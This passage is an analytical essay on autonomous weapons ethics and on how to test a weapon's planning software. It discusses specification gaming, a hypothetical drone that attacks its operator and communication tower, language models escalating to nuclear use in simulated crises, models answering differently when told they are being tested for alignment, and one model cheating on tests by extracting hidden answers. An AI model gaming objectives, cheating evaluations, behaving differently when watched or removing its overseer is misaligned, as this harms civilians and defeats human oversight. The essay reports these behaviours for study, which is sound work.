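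Asaro compares the decision to kill with a trial. A defendant has a right to have people consider the evidence, question whether a rule fits the case and hear an appeal. A program that applied the rules automatically would take away this right even if its verdicts were accurate. In war, he argues, a person must likewise consider the lives at stake before taking them, or the killing is arbitrary. A commander may delegate this duty to another responsible person and supervise them, but cannot delegate it to software, which is not responsible for anything.

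Others focus more on how the weapon treats its victims. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of a life and that its algorithms reduce people to data points. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that autonomous killing also dehumanises the people who use the weapons, partly by making killing routine. Taddeo and Blanchard note that this kind of objection does not depend on how sophisticated the technology is. It also applies to enemy fighters, whom the law allows soldiers to kill.

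Asaro objects to delegating the decision, not to encoding ethics. He would welcome software that predicted civilian harm better than people can, if it advised a person who made the final choice.

Two American legal scholars, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, reply that the argument ends in a moral principle that people either accept or do not. Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, which was written for human beings and relies on their judgment. But the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group he co-founded, says in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that it declared a new principle and never claimed to be able to prove it from law, philosophy or science.

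Anderson and Waxman are right that the argument will not persuade someone who cares only about the number of deaths. But the view that only this number matters is also a moral principle that people either accept or do not.

Amanda Sharkey (2018) instead advises critics not to rely on human dignity alone, because the idea is ambiguous and other weapons also compromise dignity. An artillery crew that shells a map reference, for example, may know nothing about the people there, so autonomous weapons are not unique in killing people whom nobody has considered individually. This comparison does not fully answer Asaro, because an officer chose to shell that place and can be asked to justify it.

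The most serious challenge to this view is Arkin's claim that machines could outperform soldiers. If he is right, banning them would lead to the deaths of civilians whom a machine would have spared. Asaro's proposal to use the software as an adviser would keep much of the benefit when a person has the time and the radio link to decide. Otherwise, his proposal would require giving up the attack, and people might die as a result. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would reduce this risk by allowing full autonomy in some defensive systems that target objects rather than people.

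In the patrol aircraft example, the objection is much stronger for the van than for the truck. A person did consider the lives of the men in the truck, though with old information, but nobody has considered the van's driver. The commander may have thought in general about the people the aircraft might meet, but Asaro requires a decision about the particular lives at stake in each use of force. The aircraft could still rank every plan and recommend one. If a person then had to approve each attack, the design would meet Asaro's requirement, but it would no longer be an autonomous weapon.

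## Whether a system would pursue the goal its designers meant

If a weapon acting alone chooses a plan that follows its orders to the letter but defeats their purpose, no human reviewer is there to stop it. Designers who limit the weapon's options, weigh ethics in its score or let a commander set its values all assume that the software will act on what they meant, but it can act only on what they wrote down or what it learned from examples.

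### Objectives that leave something out

*Specification gaming* means satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. A planner searches for the plan with the highest score, which may be one its designers would have rejected at once if they had thought of it. This can happen even when the software neither misunderstands its task nor intends to cheat.

A system often pursues the wrong goal because its designers left something out of the objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they may not be able to list everything else the robot could damage.

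The patrol aircraft has the same problem, because its score covers only mission value and civilian casualties. Two plans that are identical except that one wrecks a village's only water pump would get the same score. An extra 0.01 in mission value would put the plan that wrecks the pump ahead.

A more general remedy is to penalise any large change to the surroundings. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a version of this in simulation. Their method penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a randomly generated goal. The idea is that an agent that preserves this ability will also tend to stay able to achieve the goal its designers should have written. Their agents completed their tasks and avoided many side effects.

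The method would transfer poorly to a weapon. Destroying a target is a large change, so the penalty could apply to the task itself. The method also protects the system's own ability to do things, and a bystander's death may hardly affect that ability.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which develops the same approach, concludes that badly specified rewards may be inevitable but need not be disastrous. It treats writing the reward as a repeated process in which designers correct their mistakes. That is a reasonable hope when the mistakes are minor, such as a robot breaking a vase, but a weapon's mistakes may kill people before anyone corrects the objective.

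### Harm that nobody records

An objective can also include the right thing but measure it badly. Suppose the patrol aircraft earns 10 points for destroying the truck and loses 5 for each civilian casualty its own cameras record. The truck is beside the market, and the planner has found four plans. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Chance of destroying the truck | Expected casualties | Expected recorded casualties | Score |
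|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait until the truck leaves the market, attack, stay and count | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Attack at the market, stay and count | 100% | 7 | 7 | −25 |
| Attack at the market, leave at once | 100% | 7 | 0.35 | **8.25** |

The last plan ranks first because the cameras would record only one casualty in twenty, and unrecorded casualties don't lower its score. The software ranks it this way without any aim of hiding casualties.

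Raising the penalty makes the ranking worse at first. At 20 points per recorded casualty, the careful attack, which involves waiting, scores −2 and ranks below holding fire, while attacking at the market and leaving still scores 3 and ranks first. Holding fire ranks first only when the penalty passes about 29 points, and no penalty, however large, would put the careful attack ahead of the careless one.

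Scoring expected harm instead of recorded harm would help if the forecasts were independent of the records. But a forecasting model trained on past missions might also underestimate harm, because attacks followed by a quick departure would look nearly harmless in its data. A constraint or a check like the ethical governor would have the same weakness if it relied on the same forecast.

Once designers knew about this gap, they could fix it by having someone else count the casualties or by making the software assume a typical crowd in any area it has not observed.

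### The drone that never attacked its operator

In 2023, a story spread that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described such a case at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In his account, the drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a person made the final decision on each attack.

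According to the society's original report, which Willison (2023) quotes, training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred outcome, so the software treated the operator's refusals as interference and attacked the operator. PolitiFact recounts that Hamilton said the software, after further training not to kill the operator, destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

None of this happened, even in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson said on 2 June that the service had run no such test, Navy Times (2023) reported. The society said in an added correction that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces the correction. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible and said the Air Force would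 not need to run the experiment to realise this, according to Gizmodo.

The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done or how likely such behaviour is, but it illustrates how an objective can go wrong. If only destroyed sites earn points and the operator sometimes prevents an attack, removing the operator can raise the score. A rule against killing the operator would still let the system destroy the tower that transmits the operator's orders, just as a penalty for breaking the vase doesn't protect anything else in the room.

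The scenario also requires the designers to make two poor choices, letting the software target its own side and giving it credit for destroying a site without approval. If it earned points only for approved attacks, it would gain nothing by cutting off the operator. But it might then raise its score by getting more attacks approved, for example by sending the commander a close-up of the truck that leaves out the market.

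### Values that software learns

Instead of writing the whole objective themselves, designers can have people rate a system's outputs and train it on the ratings. Developers use such methods to make language models more helpful and less harmful. Examples can convey some common sense that nobody would think to write down, including that people generally do not want their vases broken.

A system that learns its goals from rated examples instead of a written objective can still learn the wrong ones, because raters can judge only what they see. If they see a report of a successful attack but no picture of the market, they may reward the careless plan. Nobody can read the finished system's priorities directly, so researchers have to infer them from its choices. Several groups have done this by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries.

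### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first of these studies. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a country for 14 turns. On every turn, they could choose among 27 kinds of action, from opening trade talks to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

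The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. No model showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. All the models built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. Some simulations became much more violent within a single turn, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps.

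Safety training made a large difference. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without it, chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. No safety-trained model did so more than about 0.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. This is encouraging for learned values, but Rivera and colleagues note that people can remove such training fairly easily.

The models never saw the escalation scores, and their instructions gave some countries conflicting aims. The study therefore shows what the models did when nobody had specified how much restraint should count, not models disobeying an instruction to be restrained. That makes it closer to the problem of the vase. All five models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

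Drinkall adapted the design in 2025 to study the choice of targets. LLaMA 3.1 attacked at least one civilian object in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. The list of available actions may have encouraged this, because 15 of the 30 were strikes and five of those were on civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Removing those five options would have prevented all such attacks.

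In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, with options from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

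Two of these results are easy to exaggerate. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of the games, but this includes alerts and threats. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and two of those were accidents caused by a rule of the game that sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one.

The effect of deadlines matters more for a planning weapon. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios, but a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have thought the model fairly restrained. The patrol aircraft could face similar pressure whenever it ran short of fuel or the convoy came close.

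### The same question asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in August 2026. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and some of the wording, and gave each resulting prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

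Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of these answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use. Actual use was under 2 per cent for every model. This rate appears far lower than Payne's figures, but the two aren't directly comparable because Payne counted whole games, in which a model had many turns and an opponent who might escalate, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A weapon that ranked plans this way might attack the truck in one run and follow it in the next, given the same information. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

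Some of the variation may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers on behalf of North Korea and 10 per cent on behalf of the United States. Jensen and colleagues did not treat any answer as correct and had no human answers for comparison, so the results can't show whether the models chose badly.

Other changes clearly should not matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues asked nine models to advise a country on whether to launch a nuclear attack, varying only the language of the question. They report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine answered when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

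### How one sentence changed the weights

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, comes closest to measuring the weights in a model's learned values. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Five features of the war could each be low or high, which gives 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, and then ten more times with an opening sentence saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

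That sentence reduced the average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 and changed what the answers depended on. The table shows the effect of changing each feature from low to high, in standard deviations, which measure how widely a model's answers vary.

| Feature of the war | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
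| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. The change came mainly from the models giving less weight to success. Their sensitivity to civilian deaths rose only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.88, which could be chance.

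Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were trying to deceive anyone, and the labels "low" and "high" cannot show how the models would trade seven deaths against two. The result is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to approve learned values before a mission, because an official might approve the weights in the right-hand column while the weapon uses those in the left-hand column.

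### Cheating on software tasks

The crisis studies mostly lack a clear objective that a model could satisfy in the wrong way, but software tests have one. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The work concerns software tasks, not weapons.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. Using its standard set-up, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges cheating and made-up research results in its report on the model.

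The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

This is good evidence that a highly capable system can pursue a score in ways its designers did not want. Some of the methods broke the task's rules, so a more complete list of rules would not necessarily have prevented them. METR adds that the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate for one set of software tasks is only weak evidence of how often a weapon's planner would cheat.

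METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to behave well, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

### Narrow systems with fixed goals

Instead of building weapons out of general-purpose language models, armed forces could use a planner with a few written goals and a short list of actions, and test it only for the places where it will operate. Attacking the operator would not be on the list. The Harpy has only one goal, and Dennis and colleagues could check every state of their aircraft program.

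This reply answers most of the alarming examples. It also has some support from researchers who worry about side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that without a better method, AI will be limited to narrow domains in which designers can list everything the system should not do. It also predicts that more capable systems will be better at finding gaps in an objective.

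A narrow system can still have a bad objective, since even a very simple program could make the choice shown in the table of four plans. But a tester could read all four plans and see the problem, whereas a tester facing a million plans would have to rely on samples.

The reply is therefore strongest for weapons that plan very little. Each goal or action that designers add to handle surprises makes a system harder to check fully. A narrow planning weapon may well be possible for the open sea, where few kinds of surprise involve civilians, but it is much harder to see how one would work beside a market.

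### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about whether a planner's search tends to select plans that score well because of flaws in its objective. A simulation could test this, because the testers would know about every casualty, including those the weapon's sensors miss. They could check whether the gap between actual and recorded harm is larger for the plans the planner ranks first than for the other plans on its list.

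If actual harm exceeds recorded harm by about the same factor in both groups, the sensors are imperfect but the ranking does not favour plans whose harm they miss. If the factor is much higher among the top-ranked plans, the ranking does favour such plans. In the example, the top plan causes 20 casualties for every one recorded, while the careful attack's recorded casualties match the actual number.

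People other than the designers would have to write the test scenarios, which should include deadlines and failed sensors. They would then repeat the test with a longer search and a larger set of actions. If the gap stayed small as the planner became more capable, the case for narrow systems would extend to weapons that plan. If the gap grew even after the designers had fixed every flaw they knew about, that case would hold only for the simplest weapons.

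Because of results like Chupilkin's, a weapon that used a language model would also need tests it could not distinguish from real missions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says there is not yet a method to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

Military officers should plan for the same scenarios as the software. Planning software that sometimes exploits its objective might still harm fewer civilians than the people it replaces, and testing the software alone can't show whether it does.

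## Whether there is a standard to test the ranking against

If officers and a weapon's software rank the same plans differently, a tester can't tell which ranking is better without cases on which people already agree. The tester also has to find out why the software gave its answer, because software that ignores civilians will still choose the right plan whenever the most effective plan is also the safest for them.

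### How many civilian deaths experts would accept

The most direct evidence on agreement comes from an Israeli experiment. In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) report how 1,483 people judged two attacks in an imaginary war. The participants were 289 academics who had published on the ethics or law of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

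In one scenario, a country is fighting off an unjustified invasion and has a brief chance to bomb the enemy's main headquarters, which would badly damage the enemy's ability to run the war. In the other, the target is a small air base, one of three. Both targets are close to densely populated areas, and the descriptions state that no attack causing less harm would achieve the same result.

Participants who accepted the target as legitimate were then asked for the largest number of civilian deaths they would allow. They could instead answer that no deaths were acceptable, that almost any number was, or that they had no reasoned answer. The table shows the answers of those who gave a number.

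| | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would allow at most 50 deaths, and another quarter would allow at least 500.

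Statman and colleagues proposed a lenient test of agreement, which a group passes if the middle half of its answers spans no more than the median. When they divided the academics and officers by nationality, no group passed. The non-American academics judging the headquarters came closest, with that range at 1.15 times the median, while the American officers judging the same target were furthest away, at 5.43 times. Academic field and combat experience made no real difference, but Americans gave higher numbers and disagreed more with one another.

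The experts understood the principle. They chose the extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle requires. But they did not share a rate for weighing military value against lives. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this rate a coefficient and says that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

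These figures come from a minority of the experts, the 66 academics and 99 officers who gave a number for the headquarters. The others did not accept the target, chose an extreme, or gave no answer.

The question was also harder than some that a planner faces, because people who disagree about the maximum number of deaths may still agree on how to rank two plans. An officer with a limit of 30 deaths and one with a limit of 200 would probably both prefer a plan that kills 7 people to one that kills 50 for the same military gain. But faced with a plan that kills 100, the first officer would hold fire and the second would attack. Holding fire is often one of the options a weapon has to rank, so this disagreement affects its ranking too.

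In *Unreliable protection*, the journal version of the study, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) doubt that the proportionality principle reliably protects civilians, even when the warring parties try to follow it. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, suggests approaching the principle through virtue ethics, by considering what a person of good character would do. That may help educate officers, but it gives a tester little to compare a planner's output with. More usefully for testing, Statman and colleagues say that experts agree on extreme cases, where the civilian harm is tiny or enormous compared with the military value.

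### Disagreement about facts, weights and weighing itself

The legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer, whose reply appears with the 2019 results, attributes part of the disagreement to the rule's vagueness. He adds that people estimate the military advantage differently and have conflicting moral intuitions. Some oppose any attack that would kill civilians, while others would accept any number of civilian deaths if the advantage were large enough.

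Suppose four officers rank the patrol aircraft's three plans on the original scale, with a worst case of 10 casualties.

| Officer | Casualties expected from the strike | Weight on the mission | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.4 | Survey |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | Strike |
| C | 7 | 0.7 | Strike |
| D | 7 | Rejects any plan expected to harm civilians | Survey |

B and C both choose the strike, B because he expects few casualties and C because she gives them less weight. If a new picture showed that the strike would cause seven casualties, B would switch to the survey and C would not. If it showed only two, A would switch to the strike and D would not. A tester who recorded only the officers' first choices would miss these differences, but could find them by changing one fact and asking again.

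Better information can settle a disagreement about facts, but someone with the authority to decide, such as a government, has to settle a disagreement about weights. Officer D refuses to trade lives, which is neither kind of disagreement, and averaging this position with the others would turn the refusal into a very high weight on lives.

The Israeli experiment could not fully separate these causes. Participants read that nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the war, so they had to estimate its value themselves. Specifying the facts would probably remove some of the disagreement. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), which reports an earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, found that judgments about the proportionality of targeted killings respond to relevant facts.

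Kremnitzer suggests expressing the military advantage, where possible, as the number of lives saved. He also suggests asking officers how many deaths among their own civilians they would consider justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. Either step would make answers easier to compare, but some disagreement would remain, especially if lives and military advantage cannot be measured on a common scale.

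### What discussion changed

Researchers in the Netherlands studied whether discussing values changes people's rankings. They held two online panels with 14 experts from the armed forces, government, research, industry and a campaign group. Twelve of the experts gave usable answers. In their scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft is protecting soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road when it detects movement behind a rock.

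The experts ranked several responses, discussed the values at stake in each, and ranked them again. Before the discussion, the combined order from most to least acceptable was:

1. Recognise weapons aimed at the soldiers, and only warn them.
2. Recognise the weapons and ask permission to attack.
3. Identify the three people by their faces, with 99 per cent confidence, as members of an opposing group, and ask permission to attack.
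4. Recognise the weapons and attack without asking.
5. Identify the people by their faces and attack without asking.
6. None of these is acceptable.

After the discussion, the fourth and fifth responses changed places. Most participants said they had not changed their order, or had not meant to, so the researchers think the discussion may have influenced some of them without their noticing. The change could also be chance, because the study had only 12 participants and no comparison group that ranked twice without a discussion.

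The discussion is better evidence of why experts disagree. A computer-vision specialist considered 99 per cent confidence too uncertain to rely on, while military participants thought the figure made the system more reliable. Their disagreement is largely about facts, and tests of the recognition software could help settle it.

In both rounds, the panels preferred every response that left the decision to attack with a person. The panels agreed on who should decide, but this does not help a system rank plans when the radio link is down and there is nobody to ask.

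### Testing the procedure instead of the answer

Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who replied to the Israeli experiment, thinks people who look for a number misunderstand the proportionality rule. He says it mainly obliges commanders to take care. Commanders must collect information about civilians, plan to reduce the harm, warn people where possible, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigate afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of a disproportionate attack, the attackers had neglected precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone merely because too many civilians died.

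A tester could check several of these duties without knowing the right number of deaths. For example, the tester could give the patrol aircraft a blurred picture of the market and see whether it looks again before ranking the strike. The tester could also check whether the aircraft's planner finds a slower but safer plan that the tester knows exists.

But a weapon could take every precaution and still carry out an attack that nearly everyone would say did excessive harm to civilians. So a test of procedure would also need some cases where people agree on the right answer.

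### DARPA's programme and Arkin's readiness score

The largest known effort to build such tests comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. Its ASIMOV programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it, according to DARPA (2024). In its call for proposals, DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values down systematically and find ways to evaluate and quantify them.

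In December 2024, DARPA awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. The winners listed by ExecutiveGov include the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. An advisory group covers ethical, legal and social questions. According to DARPA's programme page, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*, success would lay the foundation for defining a benchmark, a more modest aim than producing a finished standard.

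In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the intended ethical measure to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s for describing how mature a technology is. Engineers can usually agree on whether a prototype worked, but no one can apply an ethical scale until people agree on what counts as working.

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has developed one approach with Lockheed Martin. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would calculate a weapon's readiness from three quantities:

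- **Ethical difficulty** describes the task, and assessors score it before any simulation.
- **Ethical capability** describes the weapon, and assessors score it from such evidence as its design and its testing records.
- **Ethical activity** is what the weapon does in many simulated variations of the task.

Their outline does not include a formula for combining the three. Each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI would get a number, sometimes followed by a letter. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements on that minimum. A letter marks an ability that exceeds what the law requires, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm further.

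Keeping the letter of the law separate is sensible, because an attack's other merits then cannot make up for its being illegal. It is less clear what the numbers above the legal minimum mean. To call a weapon 20 per cent better than that minimum, its designers would have to choose what to measure, such as deaths or mistaken identifications.

Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with the governor's convoy scenario but do not report any scores.

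### From five principles to 135 observables

In May 2026, another team with DARPA funding published a benchmark it had tested on a simulated aircraft. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Pentagon's principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A simulator can't record whether a drone is "responsible", so the paper breaks the principles down in three stages.

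They first derive 43 key attributes, such as detecting objects. They use these to derive 121 behaviours, such as detecting the objects that matter for the task, and then 135 observables that software can record, such as detecting a particular vehicle. An item at one level can count towards several items at the level above.

A user describes a mission in ordinary language, perhaps with one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away, and a language model converts the description into simulator settings. Other software varies the settings, so one description can produce thousands of tests.

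Each observable has a difficulty rating of up to 100, based on the test conditions. For detecting vehicles, Diller and colleagues' example uses the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. Each condition is rated, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty of the observable. If the rain is light enough to rate 20 and the other conditions rate 30 or more, the observable rates 20.

This rule is meant to avoid giving a system too much credit, but it can make a hard test look easy. Under the example table, dense fog late in the day without rain would rate only 10, the same as a clear midday.

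Rain and fog also make a vehicle harder to see without making it harder to decide whether to attack. The patrol aircraft's choice beside the market would be just as hard in perfect visibility. Diller and colleagues do vary the number of civilians and how close they are, and designers can give each observable its own table of conditions. But someone would then have to decide, for example, whether 40 bystanders make a choice twice as hard as 20 do.

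REBAR reports two results, a score and a "confidence", which is the share of observables that the system passed. In a worked example, a system faces three observables with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80.

| | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | 30 | 100% |
| Fails only the easiest | 50 | 67% |

The score is the lowest difficulty among the observables that the system passed, so failing the easiest one raises the score. A buyer who looked only at the score would therefore prefer a system that failed the easiest observable. Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately.

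### What the simulated quadrotor did

Diller and colleagues tested a small four-rotor drone that had to find and report on military equipment such as a mobile radar. Its software received rough locations, the age of each report and an order of priority, then chose where to search first with limited resources. In two runs that differed only in the order of priority, the drone made different search decisions and flew different routes.

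They then generated 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and the number and closeness of civilians. The quadrotor classified civilians and enemy forces well and usually completed its mission. But its confidence for not marking targets near bystanders was low, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

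This finding is a good argument for such benchmarks. The quadrotor could recognise bystanders but did not take proper account of them, so a test of its recognition software or its success rate would have missed the problem. REBAR can also replace the drone's detections with correct ones from the simulator, so if a system still marks targets beside bystanders, the fault is in its reasoning rather than its vision.

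However, Diller and colleagues have reported results for only one system. Until someone tests a second one that protects bystanders well, it is unclear how reliably REBAR distinguishes good systems from bad ones.

### What a good score would show

The two runs with different priorities show that the quadrotor's software uses the priorities it receives. Those priorities ranked targets, so the runs do not show whether any ethical consideration affected the plan. A tester could run the same experiment on an ethical weight. The table illustrates what the tester would learn, using the patrol aircraft from the earlier example. It lists the aircraft's first choice under each of the two scales, one with an assumed worst case of 10 casualties and the other with 50.

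| Weight on the mission | First choice, worst case 10 | First choice, worst case 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Survey | Survey |
| 0.2 | Survey | Tracking |
| 0.4 | Survey | Strike |
| 0.6 | Tracking | Strike |
| 0.7 | Strike | Strike |

On both scales, the aircraft moves from the survey to tracking and then to the strike as the mission's weight increases. A tester who checked only whether the weight affects the plan would pass both versions, even though one penalises each casualty five times as heavily as the other at any given weight. To find out in which version the weight has the right effect, the tester must know when the plan should change, which depends on the exchange rate that the experts in the Israeli experiment could not agree on.

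Ethics may still influence a plan that stays the same when the weights change. A constraint may already have removed the strike from the options, and no change in the weights will bring it back.

The benchmark contains unlabelled weights of its own. In the worked example, each observable counts equally towards confidence, so a system that passes three observables about detecting vehicles, people and buildings but fails a fourth about sparing bystanders has a confidence of 75 per cent. If the designers split "vehicles" into cars, lorries and buses, the same system passes five observables out of six and its confidence rises to 83 per cent. Its treatment of bystanders is no better, but that failure now carries less weight.

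Users can also change the difficulty tables. This is reasonable because armed forces operate in different places, but it means two forces could report the same score for tests of very different difficulty. Scores can be compared only if each is reported with its tables and the full list of observables.

Diller and colleagues acknowledge that breaking down the principles takes a lot of expert work, and that a simulation cannot measure some important things, such as whether a physical kill switch works.

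### What evidence would settle the matter

A convincing standard would have to start with people's judgments. Researchers could give a large group of judges written cases that state each plan's expected casualties, chance of success and military advantage. The judges would rank the plans, and the researchers would count separately anyone who refused to weigh lives. The test would include the cases on which, say, nine in ten judges agreed.

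Developers would see some of these cases while building the software, and the testers would hold back the rest. The 141-person survey behind the Relative Ethical Violation model could not provide this check, because the model's designers fitted and tested it on the same six scenarios. Kremnitzer thinks lawyers cannot rely on court rulings about wartime proportionality, so he suggests holding mock trials about a range of situations, which would be another source of cases.

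Testers would change one fact at a time in the held-out cases to find out whether ethics produced the software's answers. As bystanders leave the area, the software should start choosing to attack at about the same point as the judges. If only the order in which the plans are listed changes, the ranking should stay the same. The judges should be tested for order effects too, because in the Israeli experiment the order of the two targets influenced the academics' answers, though apparently not the officers'.

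The standard would also need judges from several countries. American experts differed consistently from the others, so a test based on one army's officers might only measure how closely a weapon follows that army's habits. Statman and colleagues treat wide agreement as only a minimum condition, because experts can agree on a mistake.

The cases on which judges disagree could still be used for testing. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan consider a policy of not attacking when in doubt, though perhaps only in conflicts that do not threaten a state's survival, since holding back can also lead to deaths. A tester could check whether software follows such a policy in a disputed case without knowing the right answer.

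The more ordinary cases judges agree on, the more the test could establish. If they agree only on extreme cases, the test could reject a weapon that would destroy a crowded market to stop one truck. It could not distinguish between a weapon that would accept 35 deaths to destroy the headquarters and one that would accept 190, because both numbers fall within the middle half of the officers' answers. If holding the facts constant narrowed that range to between 30 and 60, the test could reject the second weapon, and the claim that no usable standard exists would be much weaker.
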